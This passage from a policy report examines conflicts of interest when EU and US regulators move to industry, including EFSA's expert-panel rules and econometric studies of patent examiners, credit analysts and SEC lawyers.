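A ban will not normally last longer than half the person's time at the EBA, so a director who leaves after a year would normally wait at most six months. Farkas had served for almost nine years, and under this guidance he could have faced a wait of one to two years before joining AFME. A lobby group will probably not leave its chief executive post empty for that long, so even a temporary ban could have meant losing the offer. A bank that wants an adviser can more easily wait.

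Change Finance welcomed the new policy as progress but doubted that it would stop the next such move, because the EBA would still weigh each ban against the right to work. The policy does leave the EBA that discretion, but the agency would now have to explain why it had departed from its published figures.

### Moves from industry into the agencies

Article 16 covers only people who leave. Barbara Gallani moved the other way in 2016, from the Food and Drink Federation, which represents British food manufacturers, to run EFSA's communications. *The EU's Blind Spot on Staff Ethics* (Alemanno, 2026) explains that the Staff Regulations require the employer to check before hiring whether a candidate has personal interests that could impair their independence. A head of communications does not assess products, so any loyalty to a former employer would mainly affect how the agency explains disputed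 findings to the public.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *European Banking Authority disregards conflicts of interest* (2020) that the EBA's chair was a former lobbyist for a big bank. The chair leads the board that approved Farkas's move, but nothing suggests that the chair's past lobbying affected the decision.

### How often EU bodies refuse

The best recent figures come from the Ombudsman's 2026 inquiry, which covered 15 agencies, including EFSA and the EBA, and cases from January 2023 to June 2025. The Ombudsman's staff read 54 files from nine of the agencies, 34 of which concerned jobs after leaving the agency. The one refusal involved a company that had a contract with the agency, and the agency feared the move would cast doubt on its decisions about that contract. In another case, an agency made an employee wait until ten months after their last access to sensitive information.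 Several approvals came with conditions, such as a ban on lobbying.

Only about half of the 34 jobs were in the private sector, so the refusal rate for moves to companies was closer to one in 17. Freund, a member of the European Parliament, quotes an earlier Ombudsman inquiry which found that the Commission had prohibited two activities in a sample of 100 decisions from 2019 to 2021. At that rate, 34 cases would produce 0.7 refusals on average, so the figures give no reason to think that the agencies are stricter or more lenient than the Commission.

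The agencies also approved all eight requests in the sample to work elsewhere during unpaid leave. Alemanno considers such leave a particular weakness of the system when officials spend it at companies connected to their former duties. Most of the eight requests were for work at other EU bodies or international organisations, so the sample gives his concern little support. However, the Ombudsman found that some files contained little reasoning about conflicts of interest.

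A low refusal rate does not prove that agencies are too lenient, because some of the jobs may have had little to do with the person's former work, and people who expect a refusal may not apply. In one inquiry, the Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission had handled a senior competition official's departure to a law firm and a corporation, according to MLex's *EU Commission handled antitrust official's move to law firm properly, Ombudsman rules* (2025).

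Conditions are useful only if agencies check that former staff follow them, but only four of the 15 agencies had provisions for doing so. Two of the four were EFSA and the EBA, which had both been publicly criticised. This suggests that the criticism did more to bring about such checks than Article 16, which applied to all the agencies.

Competitors and campaign groups could help spot breaches if they knew the conditions. The EBA publishes the main points of its decisions on senior staff soon after it makes them, while the Commission waits for its annual report. In 2024 O'Reilly asked the Commission to promptly publish its restrictions on a former senior competition official. According to Euronews (2024), the commissioner responsible for staff replied that he had no legal basis to do so and that the details would appear in the next annual report, due in the first part of 2025. The Commission's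 *Staff and ethics* page dates that report 3 November 2025. The official had left by August 2024, so a standard twelve-month lobbying ban would have expired before the report came out.

In 2024 the EU institutions created a joint ethics body, but it covers only their members, such as commissioners and parliamentarians. The European Parliament had wanted it to cover staff too. According to Alemanno, the Commission objected that the Staff Regulations already set identical standards for the whole civil service. The 2026 inquiry found that agencies apply these standards quite differently. One agency published information about its executive director but not its other senior managers. The agency a person is leaving still decides whether the next job is acceptable, and the Ombudsman can criticise that decision but cannot overturn it.

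## The European Food Safety Authority's disputes over its outside experts

The outside experts on the panels that adopt EFSA's scientific opinions typically work for universities, research institutes or national agencies, and many have received money from companies that make food, pesticides or genetically engineered plants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 58 per cent of panel members as having financial ties to industry in 2013 and 46 per cent in 2017. EFSA counts fewer ties as conflicts of interest and says it keeps such conflicts off its panels. It has made its criteria stricter several times since 2011, largely under political pressure. Nobody appears to have shown that a member's ties changed the content of an opinion.

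### How the panels work

An EFSA opinion starts with a question from the European Commission, the European Parliament or a member state, or with a company's application to sell a product. EFSA gives the request to the panel for that subject, such as pesticides, nutrition or GMOs. According to EFSA, a smaller working group usually reviews the evidence and writes a draft, which the panel then discusses and adopts. A separate Scientific Committee develops methods for use across the panels.

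Industry products account for about two-thirds of EFSA's workload. The company that wants approval supplies the studies, and an expert panel judges them without running experiments. People who are good at judging such studies have often run some themselves, perhaps with company funding. EU research policy encourages scientists to work with industry, and some public institutes now sell research to companies. Britain privatised its national food safety laboratory in 2015, and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, a large contract research organisation, gets at least 35 per cent of its funding from the private sector.

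Members also need another income. In 2017 EFSA paid them €385 for each day of a panel meeting, plus expenses, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment Errors* (2017).

### The chair who left for an industry institute

The best-known case at EFSA involved Diana Banati, a Hungarian scientist who had chaired the agency's management board since 2008 but wrote no scientific opinions. From September 2010 critics objected that she also sat on the board of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which food, chemical and pesticide companies fund. She gave up the ILSI seat, and in October 2011 EFSA's board re-elected her as chair, according to Testbiotech's *Chair of Management Board at EFSA quits because of conflict of interests* (2012).

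Seven months later Banati accepted a job at ILSI. EFSA said the post was incompatible with her role on the board and asked her to resign, which she did on 8 May (EFSA 2012). EFSA could not have forbidden the job, because Article 16 of the Staff Regulations covers employees and she was not one. Panel members are not employees either, so they can also join a company without asking permission. Since then EFSA has required former board members to report, for two years after leaving, any work that overlaps with its own, and it publishes a register of these reports. Its current rules do not require this of former panel members.

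The resignation came at a bad time for the agency. Each year the European Parliament votes on whether to approve how EU agencies have spent their budgets, a step called discharge. On 10 May 2012 it postponed that vote for EFSA and two other agencies, as Agence Europe's *Conflicts of interest* (2012) reported. One reason in EFSA's case was the agency's handling of conflicts of interest. Postponing discharge is a public rebuke that Parliament can repeat every year, though it does not take money away from an agency.

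### What the auditors found

In 2011 Parliament had also asked the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, to examine how agencies dealt with conflicts of interest. The auditors chose EFSA and the agencies for medicines, chemicals and aviation, all of which make decisions about health and safety. The court's *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) concluded that none of the four managed conflicts adequately, though EFSA and the medicines agency had the most advanced procedures. The chemicals agency kept its employees' declarations of interests in sealed envelopes and had not reviewed them, and the aviation agency mostly did not collect declarations.

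EFSA collected and read declarations of interest, but its criteria for judging them were vague. In one case, most members of an EFSA scientific body had promoted a concept in publications and workshops before the body analysed it. In another, two experts were advising a private organisation about a concept while reviewing it for EFSA. EFSA saw no conflict in either case.

The auditors also found that EFSA treated links to the same organisation differently for board members and experts. Two members of its management board gave up positions in a worldwide non-profit organisation, funded mainly by the food industry, after criticism in the media, but six of EFSA's experts still had links to it. The auditors did not name the organisation, but their description fits ILSI.

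The European Court of Auditors finished its fieldwork in October 2011, just before EFSA introduced new rules, so its findings covered the old system. EFSA replied that it had already adopted many of the court's recommendations, according to EUbusiness' *Food safety watchdog among four slammed by EU court*.

### Two ways of counting

EFSA first applied its new policy in spring 2012, when it renewed eight of its ten panels and barred 85 experts from joining. Corporate Europe Observatory and the journalist Stéphane Horel then checked the result, using only what the experts had declared to EFSA and not looking for omissions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Unhappy meal* (2013) reports that 122 of 209 members, or 58 per cent, had at least one conflict of interest, including 17 of the 20 on the nutrition panel. Most of the conflicts came from research funding and private consultancy.

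The group repeated the exercise for the panels appointed in 2015, using a simpler but comparable method. It counted two kinds of tie from the previous five years. A direct tie meant that a company whose products EFSA regulates had paid the expert or the expert's research team, or that the expert owned shares in it. An indirect tie meant a position in an organisation that got more than 20 per cent of its funding from such companies. Of the 211 experts, 46 per cent had at least one kind of tie. Direct ties applied to 26.5 per cent and indirect ties to 30.3 per cent, with both figures including the 10.9 per cent who had both.

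Those 41 include people who may never have taken money from a company themselves. For example, the group counted employees of the Fraunhofer Institute because of how the institute earns its income. Counting only direct payments would lower the share from almost half to about a quarter.

A bigger disagreement is about which company ties count as conflicts of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory considered ties to any company in EFSA's whole remit, from pesticides to baby food. EFSA considers whether an expert's outside work falls within the subject of their panel. In its reply to the first count, EFSA (2013) gave the example of an animal welfare expert who does research on human nutrition for a company. It saw no reason why this should impair the expert's judgment about animals.

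By EFSA's own account, none of these people should have had a conflict, because it had screened and accepted them all under its own definition. Corporate Europe Observatory thought that even under those rules EFSA should have rejected seven panel chairs and three vice-chairs, about 5 per cent of the 209 members. EFSA replied that it had applied its rules correctly. In 2017 it called the new figures misleading and accused the campaigners of chasing headlines, according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017).

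EFSA's example is fair, but it works only if the company has no business before the animal welfare panel, and large food companies sell many kinds of product. If a scientist wants to keep a funder happy, the funder's interest in the panel's decisions matters much more than the topic of the funded research. Checking which companies had applications or other interests before each panel would catch this problem without excluding everyone the campaigners counted.

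Corporate Europe Observatory stressed that a conflict of interest did not reflect on an expert's integrity, and blamed EFSA for what it called a "recruitment error". It also found that 52 per cent of the 2015 members had served on the previous panels, and that in 2013 these returning members had been as likely to have ties as everyone else. EFSA had apparently not favoured those without ties when reappointing members.

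### How the rules tightened

The policy that EFSA wrote in 2011 and first used in 2012 judged each expert's interests against the subject of the panel. Robinson (2013), writing with other campaigners in a public health journal, said that EFSA had acted under pressure from Parliament. The new policy still let a scientist join a panel immediately after working for an industry body. By 2017 EFSA required a two-year gap, but again only for work on the panel's subject.

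In April 2014 the European Parliament voted for a ban on experts with ties to the food and farming industries, as GMWatch's *European Parliament demands stricter regulation of conflicts of interest at EFSA* (2014) reported. By 2017 it had asked four years in a row for a two-year cooling-off period covering every company whose products EFSA assesses and any organisation those companies fund. It also wanted the cooling-off period to apply to research funding.

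In June 2017, EFSA adopted a policy that barred experts from joining a panel within two years of working as a manager, consultant or scientific adviser for a company in the panel's field. It also required officials from national governments who took part in EFSA's work to publish their declarations of interests. When EFSA assessed the weedkiller glyphosate, 80 per cent of the national officials involved had refused to make their names public.

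The 2017 reform did not meet Parliament's main demand, a cooling-off period covering organisations working in any area of EFSA's remit. EFSA wrote in its press release that the period applied to "areas covered by EFSA's remit", but Corporate Europe Observatory noticed that the policy itself covered only matters within the mandate of the expert's own panel. Research funding from industry remained acceptable up to 25 per cent of the relevant budget. EFSA later acknowledged that requests from Parliament and civil society had prompted the reform, though the agency still decided how far it went.

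EFSA's board adopted the current policy in June 2024, and detailed rules took effect in March 2025. The strictest rules bar anyone who works for the food industry, or holds shares in a company that EFSA's work affects, from joining any panel, whatever its subject and however small the holding. EFSA applies the same approach to NGOs and other lobbying organisations, so a toxicologist employed by an environmental group that lobbies on pesticides is as ineligible as one employed by Syngenta.

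EFSA disqualifies people for two years after they have worked in industry, or have done consultancy, advisory or management work on the panel's subject. Work for a public institution generally does not count, because EFSA assumes that it serves the public interest. The exception is risk management, which means deciding what to do about a danger rather than measuring it. An official who helps decide whether a country should ban a pesticide may not assess pesticides for EFSA until two years after leaving that job. EFSA thus treats this kind of government role as a possible source of bias, which the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates hardly do in their staff rules.

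EFSA defends stopping there by arguing, much as Michael Osterholm did about WHO's flu advisers, that excluding people for every tie would deprive the agency of expertise it needs.

### One application under the current rules

Under the *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025), a toxicologist at a public university who applied to join the panel that assesses food additives would have to declare her interests for the past five years, along with her husband's.

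| What she declares | Result under EFSA's 2025 rules | Result under Corporate Europe Observatory's 2017 test |
|---|---|---|
| Her university job | No conflict | No conflict, unless regulated companies supply over 20 per cent of the university's funding |
| Advice to a sweetener maker, which ended 14 months ago and brought in 7.5 per cent of her income last year | Ineligible for another 10 months | Direct conflict for another 46 months |
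| €400,000 of research on additives over two years, of which companies paid €90,000 | No conflict, because 22.5 per cent is below the limit | Direct conflict |
| Her husband's job as an accountant at a dairy company | No conflict, because dairy is outside the panel's subject | Conflict |
| Her own study of a sweetener, one of many that the panel will review | Eligible, but she must stay out when the panel reviews her study | Not part of the count |

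An EFSA officer compares the expert's declaration with a table of permitted and forbidden interests, and the legal department checks the result. Her link to the sweetener maker disqualifies her from a panel seat, and EFSA cannot make an exception. It could let her join a working group, but only if her knowledge was essential, nobody else suitable was available and she could not contribute enough as a "hearing expert". Hearing experts present information and answer questions, but they may not draft the opinion, join the panel's deliberations or vote.

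After ten months she could become a member, or even the chair. If the sweetener maker had provided more than a quarter of her income, EFSA would have treated the work as industry employment, and she would have had to wait two years to join and five to become chair.

EFSA's panel members must report any change in their interests within 45 days and mention new ones aloud at the start of each meeting. Twice a year EFSA checks a random sample of declarations, and it can ask for tax records. Penalties for hiding a disqualifying interest can range from a letter of reprimand to dismissal and a ten-year ban.

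Some of the authority's limits on experts' financial interests are odd. An expert may not own any shares in a food company, but can sell a large holding one day and be eligible the next. The limit on research funding is based on companies' share of the budget, not the amount they give. A laboratory with a €2 million budget for relevant research may take €500,000 from companies, while one with €100,000 exceeds the limit if it takes €26,000. The larger sum probably creates more dependence, since more salaries rest on it, yet only the smaller laboratory's head is disqualified. Company contributions to projects under public programmes, such as the EU's research programme, do not count towards the limit.

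The rules also never restrict a member because of research funding outside the panel's subject, the same gap that EFSA's example of the animal welfare expert left open. A company could therefore fund this toxicologist's research on nutrition while she took part in her panel's assessment of one of the company's additives.

### The new GMO panel

EFSA renewed its panels in July 2024 for five years. Testbiotech, the German group that had complained about Suzy Renckens's move to Syngenta, then read the declarations of the 16 members of the new GMO panel. GMWatch, a campaign website critical of genetic engineering, reported that Testbiotech found almost half the members help to develop engineered plants, including plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. Five had applied for patents on such plants, often together with companies. Testbiotech also said the panel's chair advises industry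 on how EFSA assesses risk.

EFSA does not seem to have answered these claims publicly, but its rules suggest how it would respond to most of them. Under those rules, developing plants at a public university is research in the public interest, so it does not count as a conflict. A member with a patent in the panel's field can stay if the patented plant is only a small part of the panel's work, but must sit out any discussion of that plant.

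The claim about the chair is harder to reconcile with the rules, which would normally disqualify any member who currently advises companies on the panel's subject, paid or unpaid. The chair may have stopped advising them long enough ago for the rules to allow it, or may have advised them as part of public duties. If neither is true, EFSA made a mistake.

Corporate Europe Observatory's test would not count everyone on Testbiotech's list as conflicted either. The group excluded what it called intellectual conflicts, such as a scientist's belief in a technology, because, it said, everyone has opinions. Its remedy for those is a panel whose members disagree with one another. By that standard, a GMO panel with some plant developers is acceptable and even useful, but one where they are close to a majority looks unbalanced. A plant developer's career may also depend on how strictly Europe regulates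 genetically modified plants, which would give the developer a stake in the panel's general approach even without company funding.

EFSA seems to exclude experts rarely. In 2025, it processed 3,089 annual declarations from experts, found eight conflicts of interest and removed the people involved from the groups concerned (EFSA, 2026). Four of the eight conflicts were in pesticides and none was in GMOs. EFSA also checked 30 experts' declarations in more detail and found them all complete.

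The number is low partly because EFSA had filled its panels the year before, and partly because of how a conflict is defined. Like the agencies' low refusal rate for departing staff, it could mean either that the rules are working well or that they are too narrow to catch much. Applying Corporate Europe Observatory's method to the current panels would help to show which, but the group's last count used declarations from December 2015.

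Contractors may deserve more attention than panel members. EFSA pays outside organisations to do part of its assessments and wants to use them more to work faster. When it checked 28 declarations from people working under such contracts and grants, half had left something out, whereas panel members had a perfect record. None of the omissions hid a conflict of interest.

### Whether strict rules keep good scientists away

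EFSA turned away 85 people in 2012 and still filled its new panels. It filled them again in 2024, under much stricter rules. If stricter rules had driven away too many experts, EFSA should have had trouble filling the panels. This makes the strongest warnings about lost expertise less convincing, although it doesn't show that the members were as good as the people EFSA rejected.

The two best-documented problems with recruiting experts would remain even if EFSA let in more people with industry ties. EFSA's director said around 2017 that national food safety organisations were increasingly reluctant to lend it their experts. EFSA could ease this problem by paying the organisations for their experts' time, as Corporate Europe Observatory suggested. The work is also unattractive to young scientists, who need publications to advance, because companies own much of the data that panels review and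 members often cannot publish papers based on it.

In its report for 2025, EFSA says that it and the member states do not have enough capacity to assess pesticides. Its rules are also looser in this area. Specialists who attend its meetings to review pesticide assessments are allowed to have worked for industry within the past two years, provided that a public institution now employs them and their former employer's application is not under review. EFSA may have decided that it could not find enough people otherwise. If so, this would be the clearest sign that a full cooling-off period excludes more expertise than the agency can spare.

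New members also need time to learn the work, as new nuclear inspectors do. EFSA answered 550 scientific questions in 2024, when the panels changed, and 610 in 2025, and it attributes the difference partly to the arrival of new members. Any large turnover has this effect, whether or not conflicts of interest cause it.

Excluding everyone with ties in the 2017 count would have meant replacing about 97 of 211 members. Excluding only those with direct ties would have reduced that to about 56, and a two-year limit instead of a five-year one would have reduced it further. EFSA replaces about half of its members at each renewal anyway, so the smaller change looks feasible over one or two terms. It would be hardest in fields where nearly all the research involves companies, but EFSA could make more use of hearing experts in those fields. This would amount to the firewall that Mintzes proposed for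 WHO, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer already works this way.

### Whether ties have changed an opinion

Corporate Europe Observatory did not test in either of its counts whether members with ties reached different conclusions from those without. The group cited medical research in which financial conflicts measurably affected conclusions. That research is a good reason to worry about EFSA's panels, but it is not evidence about any particular opinion. The Court of Auditors examined procedures and did not reassess the science.

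Sue Davies, who became chair of EFSA's board after Banati, argued in *EFSA striking 'correct balance' in safeguarding impartiality of scientific advice* (2014) that no single expert, including a panel's chair, can unduly influence the whole group's decisions. This is more reassuring when one member has an unusual tie than when half the panel has similar ties, because colleagues who share a bias are unlikely to correct it.

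Such a bias would probably do the most damage if it shaped the methods that panels use. An expert who favours one company's product has to persuade colleagues who can read the same studies, but a method that overlooks a type of harm affects every later assessment that relies on it, even if no expert favours any company. The auditors came closest to this problem in the case where most members of an EFSA body had already promoted the concept they were analysing. They faulted how EFSA had judged the conflict of interest but did not say whether the concept was wrong.

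The effect of ties would be hard to measure statistically. Panels adopt opinions as a group, and in 2013 members with conflicts, as the campaigners defined them, were the majority on all panels but one, so there was little basis for comparison. A researcher could check whether opinions on similar products changed after a panel lost many members with ties, but new evidence and guidance would often have arrived at the same time.

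EFSA has looked for bias in individual cases itself. Before the 2012 audit, two experts resigned from its panels after it began proceedings against them for breach of trust, its term for failing to declare interests properly. EFSA then reviewed the opinions they had worked on to see how much the experts had influenced those opinions and whether their conflicts had caused bias. The auditors described these reviews but did not report the results. The 2025 rules require EFSA to do a similar review whenever it suspends or dismisses an expert for hiding a conflict, but do not require it to publish the findings.

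## What statistical studies find about regulators who change sides

The people who investigated Suzy Renckens, Adam Farkas and WHO's flu advisers found no decision that a job or a fee had changed, but most of them had no means of finding one. Economists have learned more by comparing thousands of decisions. In patents and credit ratings, they could trace decisions to one person and that person to a next employer. They found that people treated their future employers more generously than others. Yet many of those who left for industry did the rest of their work at least as well as their colleagues. The evidence on whether cooling-off periods improve decisions is thinner, and nearly all of this research concerns the United States.

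### Why one case is seldom enough

A single job move can prove influence if someone confesses. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, pleaded guilty to a corruption felony for inflating the price of a $23.5 billion aircraft lease with Boeing, her future employer, and received a nine-month jail sentence. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) cites her case as an example of a favour exchanged for a job.

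Without a confession, an investigator knows only that an official made a decision that favoured a company and later took a job there. The official may have been lenient to get the job, or may be lenient with everyone, or the company may have had a good case. The official may also have admired the company all along, and for that reason approved its application and later applied to work there. In that case the job did not influence the decision. Economists call this problem selection, because the people who go to work for a company differ from those who do not.

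To separate influence from selection, a researcher needs many comparable decisions, the name of the person who made each one, and that person's next employer. The researcher can then compare each person's decisions with those of colleagues who judged the same kind of file. It helps a great deal if the agency assigns files at random, so that nobody can pick the easy ones, and if later events reveal which decisions were mistakes.

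Even a study with all of this can miss some bias. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) point out in *Closing the Revolving Door* that it can identify job seekers only by the jobs they got. An official who was lenient in the hope of an offer that never came counts as one of the colleagues who stayed, which makes the leavers look less unusual than they are. Because these studies compare officials with others in the same agency, they also miss any bias that all of them share, and could find nothing even if the whole agency were captured.

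### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

The US Patent and Trademark Office comes closest to meeting these requirements. It sends each application to a narrow technical unit, which assigns it to an examiner roughly at random. A supervisor has to sign off on the decision but is usually too busy to do more. Most inventors apply through a law firm, and the cover sheet on the office's letters names the examiner and the law firm but not the inventor's company. Many examiners later join such firms. An examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years at the office, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000.

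In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them, then used the patent office's lists of licensed practitioners to see which firms had hired those examiners. The office granted 63 per cent of applications overall, but examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firms that later hired them.

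The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which measures each examiner against their own record with other firms and each firm against its record with other examiners. Neither an examiner's general leniency nor a firm's unusually good applications could explain the result. An affinity between a particular examiner and a particular firm still could, if it led to both the patents and the job.

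Tabakovic and Wollmann tested for this in several ways. An examiner who wants to live in Chicago does not know which firm there will have a vacancy, and so has reason to be generous to several. Examiners granted about 5 percentage points more of the applications from other firms in their future employer's postal district. The favour also varied with the job market, averaging 7.4 points in years of weak private hiring and 16 points in strong years. Sincere admiration for a firm seems unlikely to explain that difference.

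They also looked at where examiners had gone to university, which was settled before the examiners reviewed any applications. Examiners tend to take jobs near their old university. Those who later left for law firms had granted more patents to firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the patent office had not. If loyalty to a home region explained this, those who stayed should have done the same.

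Tabakovic and Wollmann's most telling test compared the quality of the patents, using the number of citations from later patents as a common but crude measure. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations. If the examiners had merely recognised good work from firms they respected, those patents should have been at least as good as others. The patents also seem to have been broader. Examiners usually make applicants add qualifying language, on average about 65 words to the shortest independent claim, but they made future employers add 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words. Errors in the data make this last result less reliable.

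This is strong evidence that officials in a government agency are lenient in the hope of a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann think a tacit understanding is more likely than an explicit agreement, since people avoid annoying someone whose favour they may soon need. But the examiners who left were competent. The patents they granted received about 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except for patents granted to future or prospective employers. Partly for this reason, Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend a ban on such moves.

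### Analysts who rate their next employer

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and their analysts often leave to work for firms they have rated. Several agencies usually rate the same large company, so researchers can compare their judgments, which they can't do with most inspectorates. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared each departing analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company. If two agencies normally agree about a company, but one starts rating it higher than the other does shortly before its analyst goes to work there, the company's finances can't explain the gap, because both agencies are rating the same finances.

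Credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they switched jobs, but Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that they inflated the ratings of other firms. Judging by market measures of credit quality, the inflated ratings had become less informative. The effect was modest, which Tabakovic and Wollmann put at about a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, found that analysts who advise investors on shares similarly skewed their earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations in the year before a company they covered hired them.

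In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) reached a more mixed conclusion. She studied 24,406 ratings that 245 analysts at Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, gave to securitised debt (loans that a bank has bundled and sold to investors) issued between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27 per cent later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated, and 13 per cent joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. She measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected the first rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not hide their own mistakes.

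The banks hired the better analysts. Someone one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at such a bank, an increase of 78 per cent. Banks may simply be able to spot talent, so Kempf also tested whether the prospect of a job made the same person work harder. One method used sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff. The other used the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other kinds of security. Both implied that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent. The second method assumes that colleagues' departures affect an analyst's work only by making a similar move more likely, which nobody can fully check. Still, the two methods agree, and this is some of the best evidence for the schooling hypothesis.

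Kempf also found favouritism towards particular banks. General optimism did not help an analyst get hired, but optimism about one bank's deals raised the chance of a job at that bank. According to an article on her work in ProMarket, an economics publication, departing analysts began to rate their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's. Because Kempf compares analysts only with their colleagues, her results cannot show whether Moody's as a whole was too generous, a criticism many made of the rating agencies after the financial crisis.

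### Officials who were tougher before they left

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the country's investor-protection laws, often leave to defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58 per cent were still at the SEC and 31 per cent had joined private law firms. Because 93 per cent of the cases were settled, wins and losses revealed little, so the study looked at the damages, whether the SEC referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive.

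In cases that involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages than those who stayed, but the two groups did not otherwise differ. The difference was much clearer among lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. These firms have the most to gain from a friend inside the agency, yet they hired the harsher lawyers. Moving from the middle of the specialisation scale to the top quarter was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were about 7 per cent more likely.

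Talent might explain some of this, since able lawyers get better results and better offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for law school and experience, and they note that lawyers who left for other kinds of firm had not been tougher, although some of them were presumably able too. However, enforcement was weaker on some measures among lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, who later joined specialist firms. The same was true of lawyers who went to firms with many former SEC staff, where contacts may matter more than skill.

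A more serious gap is that the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but never charged. A lawyer who wanted to do a future employer a favour would attract less attention by letting a case drop before charges than by prosecuting it leniently. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by looking at heavily publicised cases, which the SEC could hardly drop, and found no extra leniency in them. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had criticised the SEC's revolving door, told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that a single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency.

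Evidence on bank supervisors is broader but less precise. Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US banking regulators. More supervisors left for the industry in the states and years with the most severe enforcement actions, the opposite of what would be expected if banks rewarded leniency. They also cite a study by Agarwal and others, in which state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings moved to the private sector more often.

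This fits the schooling hypothesis, but it also fits a simpler account, in which banks in trouble with their supervisors urgently need people who know the rules and hire them whether or not they were strict regulators. Lucca and colleagues call their own evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent", because statewide totals can hide favours to individual banks. Their clearest finding is that banking regulators began to leave sooner. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed three years or more, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The most educated tended to leave soonest.

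Insurance is a counterexample. Each US state has a commissioner who oversees insurers with wide discretion. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, found that 38 per cent of commissioners later worked in the industry, and that they had been more lenient than the others about whether insurers held enough money to pay claims. During the 2008 financial crisis, insurers in these commissioners' states overstated their capital by up to 10 per cent.

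### What companies get for hiring an official

Other studies examine what changes at a company after it hires a former official. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied US financial firms from 2001 to 2015 and found that a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, relative to its industry, on the day it announced such a hire. Investors evidently expected some benefit, but the price rise does not show whether they expected it to come from the official's expertise or from contacts at the agency. The firms then became less risky, partly because they put more effort into managing risk. This suggests that they benefited from expertise, because a firm that had gained protection from its supervisor would have had less reason to make that effort.

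Emery and Faccio studied 187 US executive agencies and nearly 13,000 companies. After a company gave a top post to someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency rose by 74 to 87 per cent. They attribute this mainly to the value of the new hire's current knowledge. The companies also became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and when they did, the price increases were 24 per cent larger. This happened mostly with simple contracts, where there should be little to renegotiate, so the value of knowledge may be hard to distinguish from influence.

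Researchers have written much less about drug regulators and international bodies. Emery and Faccio cite a study by Bien and Prasad of 55 medical reviewers who assessed cancer drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010. Fifteen of them (27 per cent) later worked or consulted for the drug industry. That is about the same share as at Moody's, but the count doesn't show whether those fifteen had been easier on the drugs. Luechinger and Moser found that share prices rose when companies appointed former European commissioners, and rose more when the commissioner came straight from office. This too measures what investors expected and doesn't show whether any commissioner had made a decision to please a future employer.

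### Why the findings differ

Separating how departing regulators do their work in general from how they treat their future employer resolves much of the apparent conflict between the studies.

| Study | People who moved | Their work in general | Their treatment of the future employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | Granted patents that drew more citations | More patents granted, of lower quality |
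| Cornaggia and colleagues | Corporate rating analysts | No inflated ratings found for other firms | Inflated ratings |
| Kempf | Analysts of securitised debt | More accurate than colleagues | Optimism about a bank's deals made a job there likelier |
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC trial lawyers | Tougher, if they joined specialist firms | Not isolated |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank supervisors | More departures when enforcement was strict | Not measured |

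Every study in the table that could separate out officials' treatment of their future employer found some favour towards it, and none of the five found that officials who left were worse at their jobs in general. In the job-offer model described earlier, a reputation for strictness can raise an official's chance of an offer from the industry, while leniency towards a particular company can raise the chance of an offer from that company. The insurance commissioners fit this pattern less well, perhaps because someone who oversees a whole industry can please most of its members with one lax policy.

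The type of employer also matters. Law firms hired both the patent examiners and the SEC lawyers. Clients pay a patent firm to obtain patents, so an examiner's leniency helps the firm directly, and the firm can see it in its own applications. A defence firm's clients, by contrast, pay because they fear the SEC, so a prosecutor with a tough record is probably a better advertisement than a lenient one. The results might have been different if the accused companies had done the hiring themselves.

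Rigour also helps regulators get hired only if employers can see it. Opposing lawyers watch a prosecutor at work, and a bank can learn which rating analysts understand its products. But a junior patent examiner spends a few years on routine files that hardly anyone reviews. Law firms advertise how many former examiners they employ, which suggests that they treat the experience itself as the qualification. An examiner who wants to stand out can do little except be easy to deal with.

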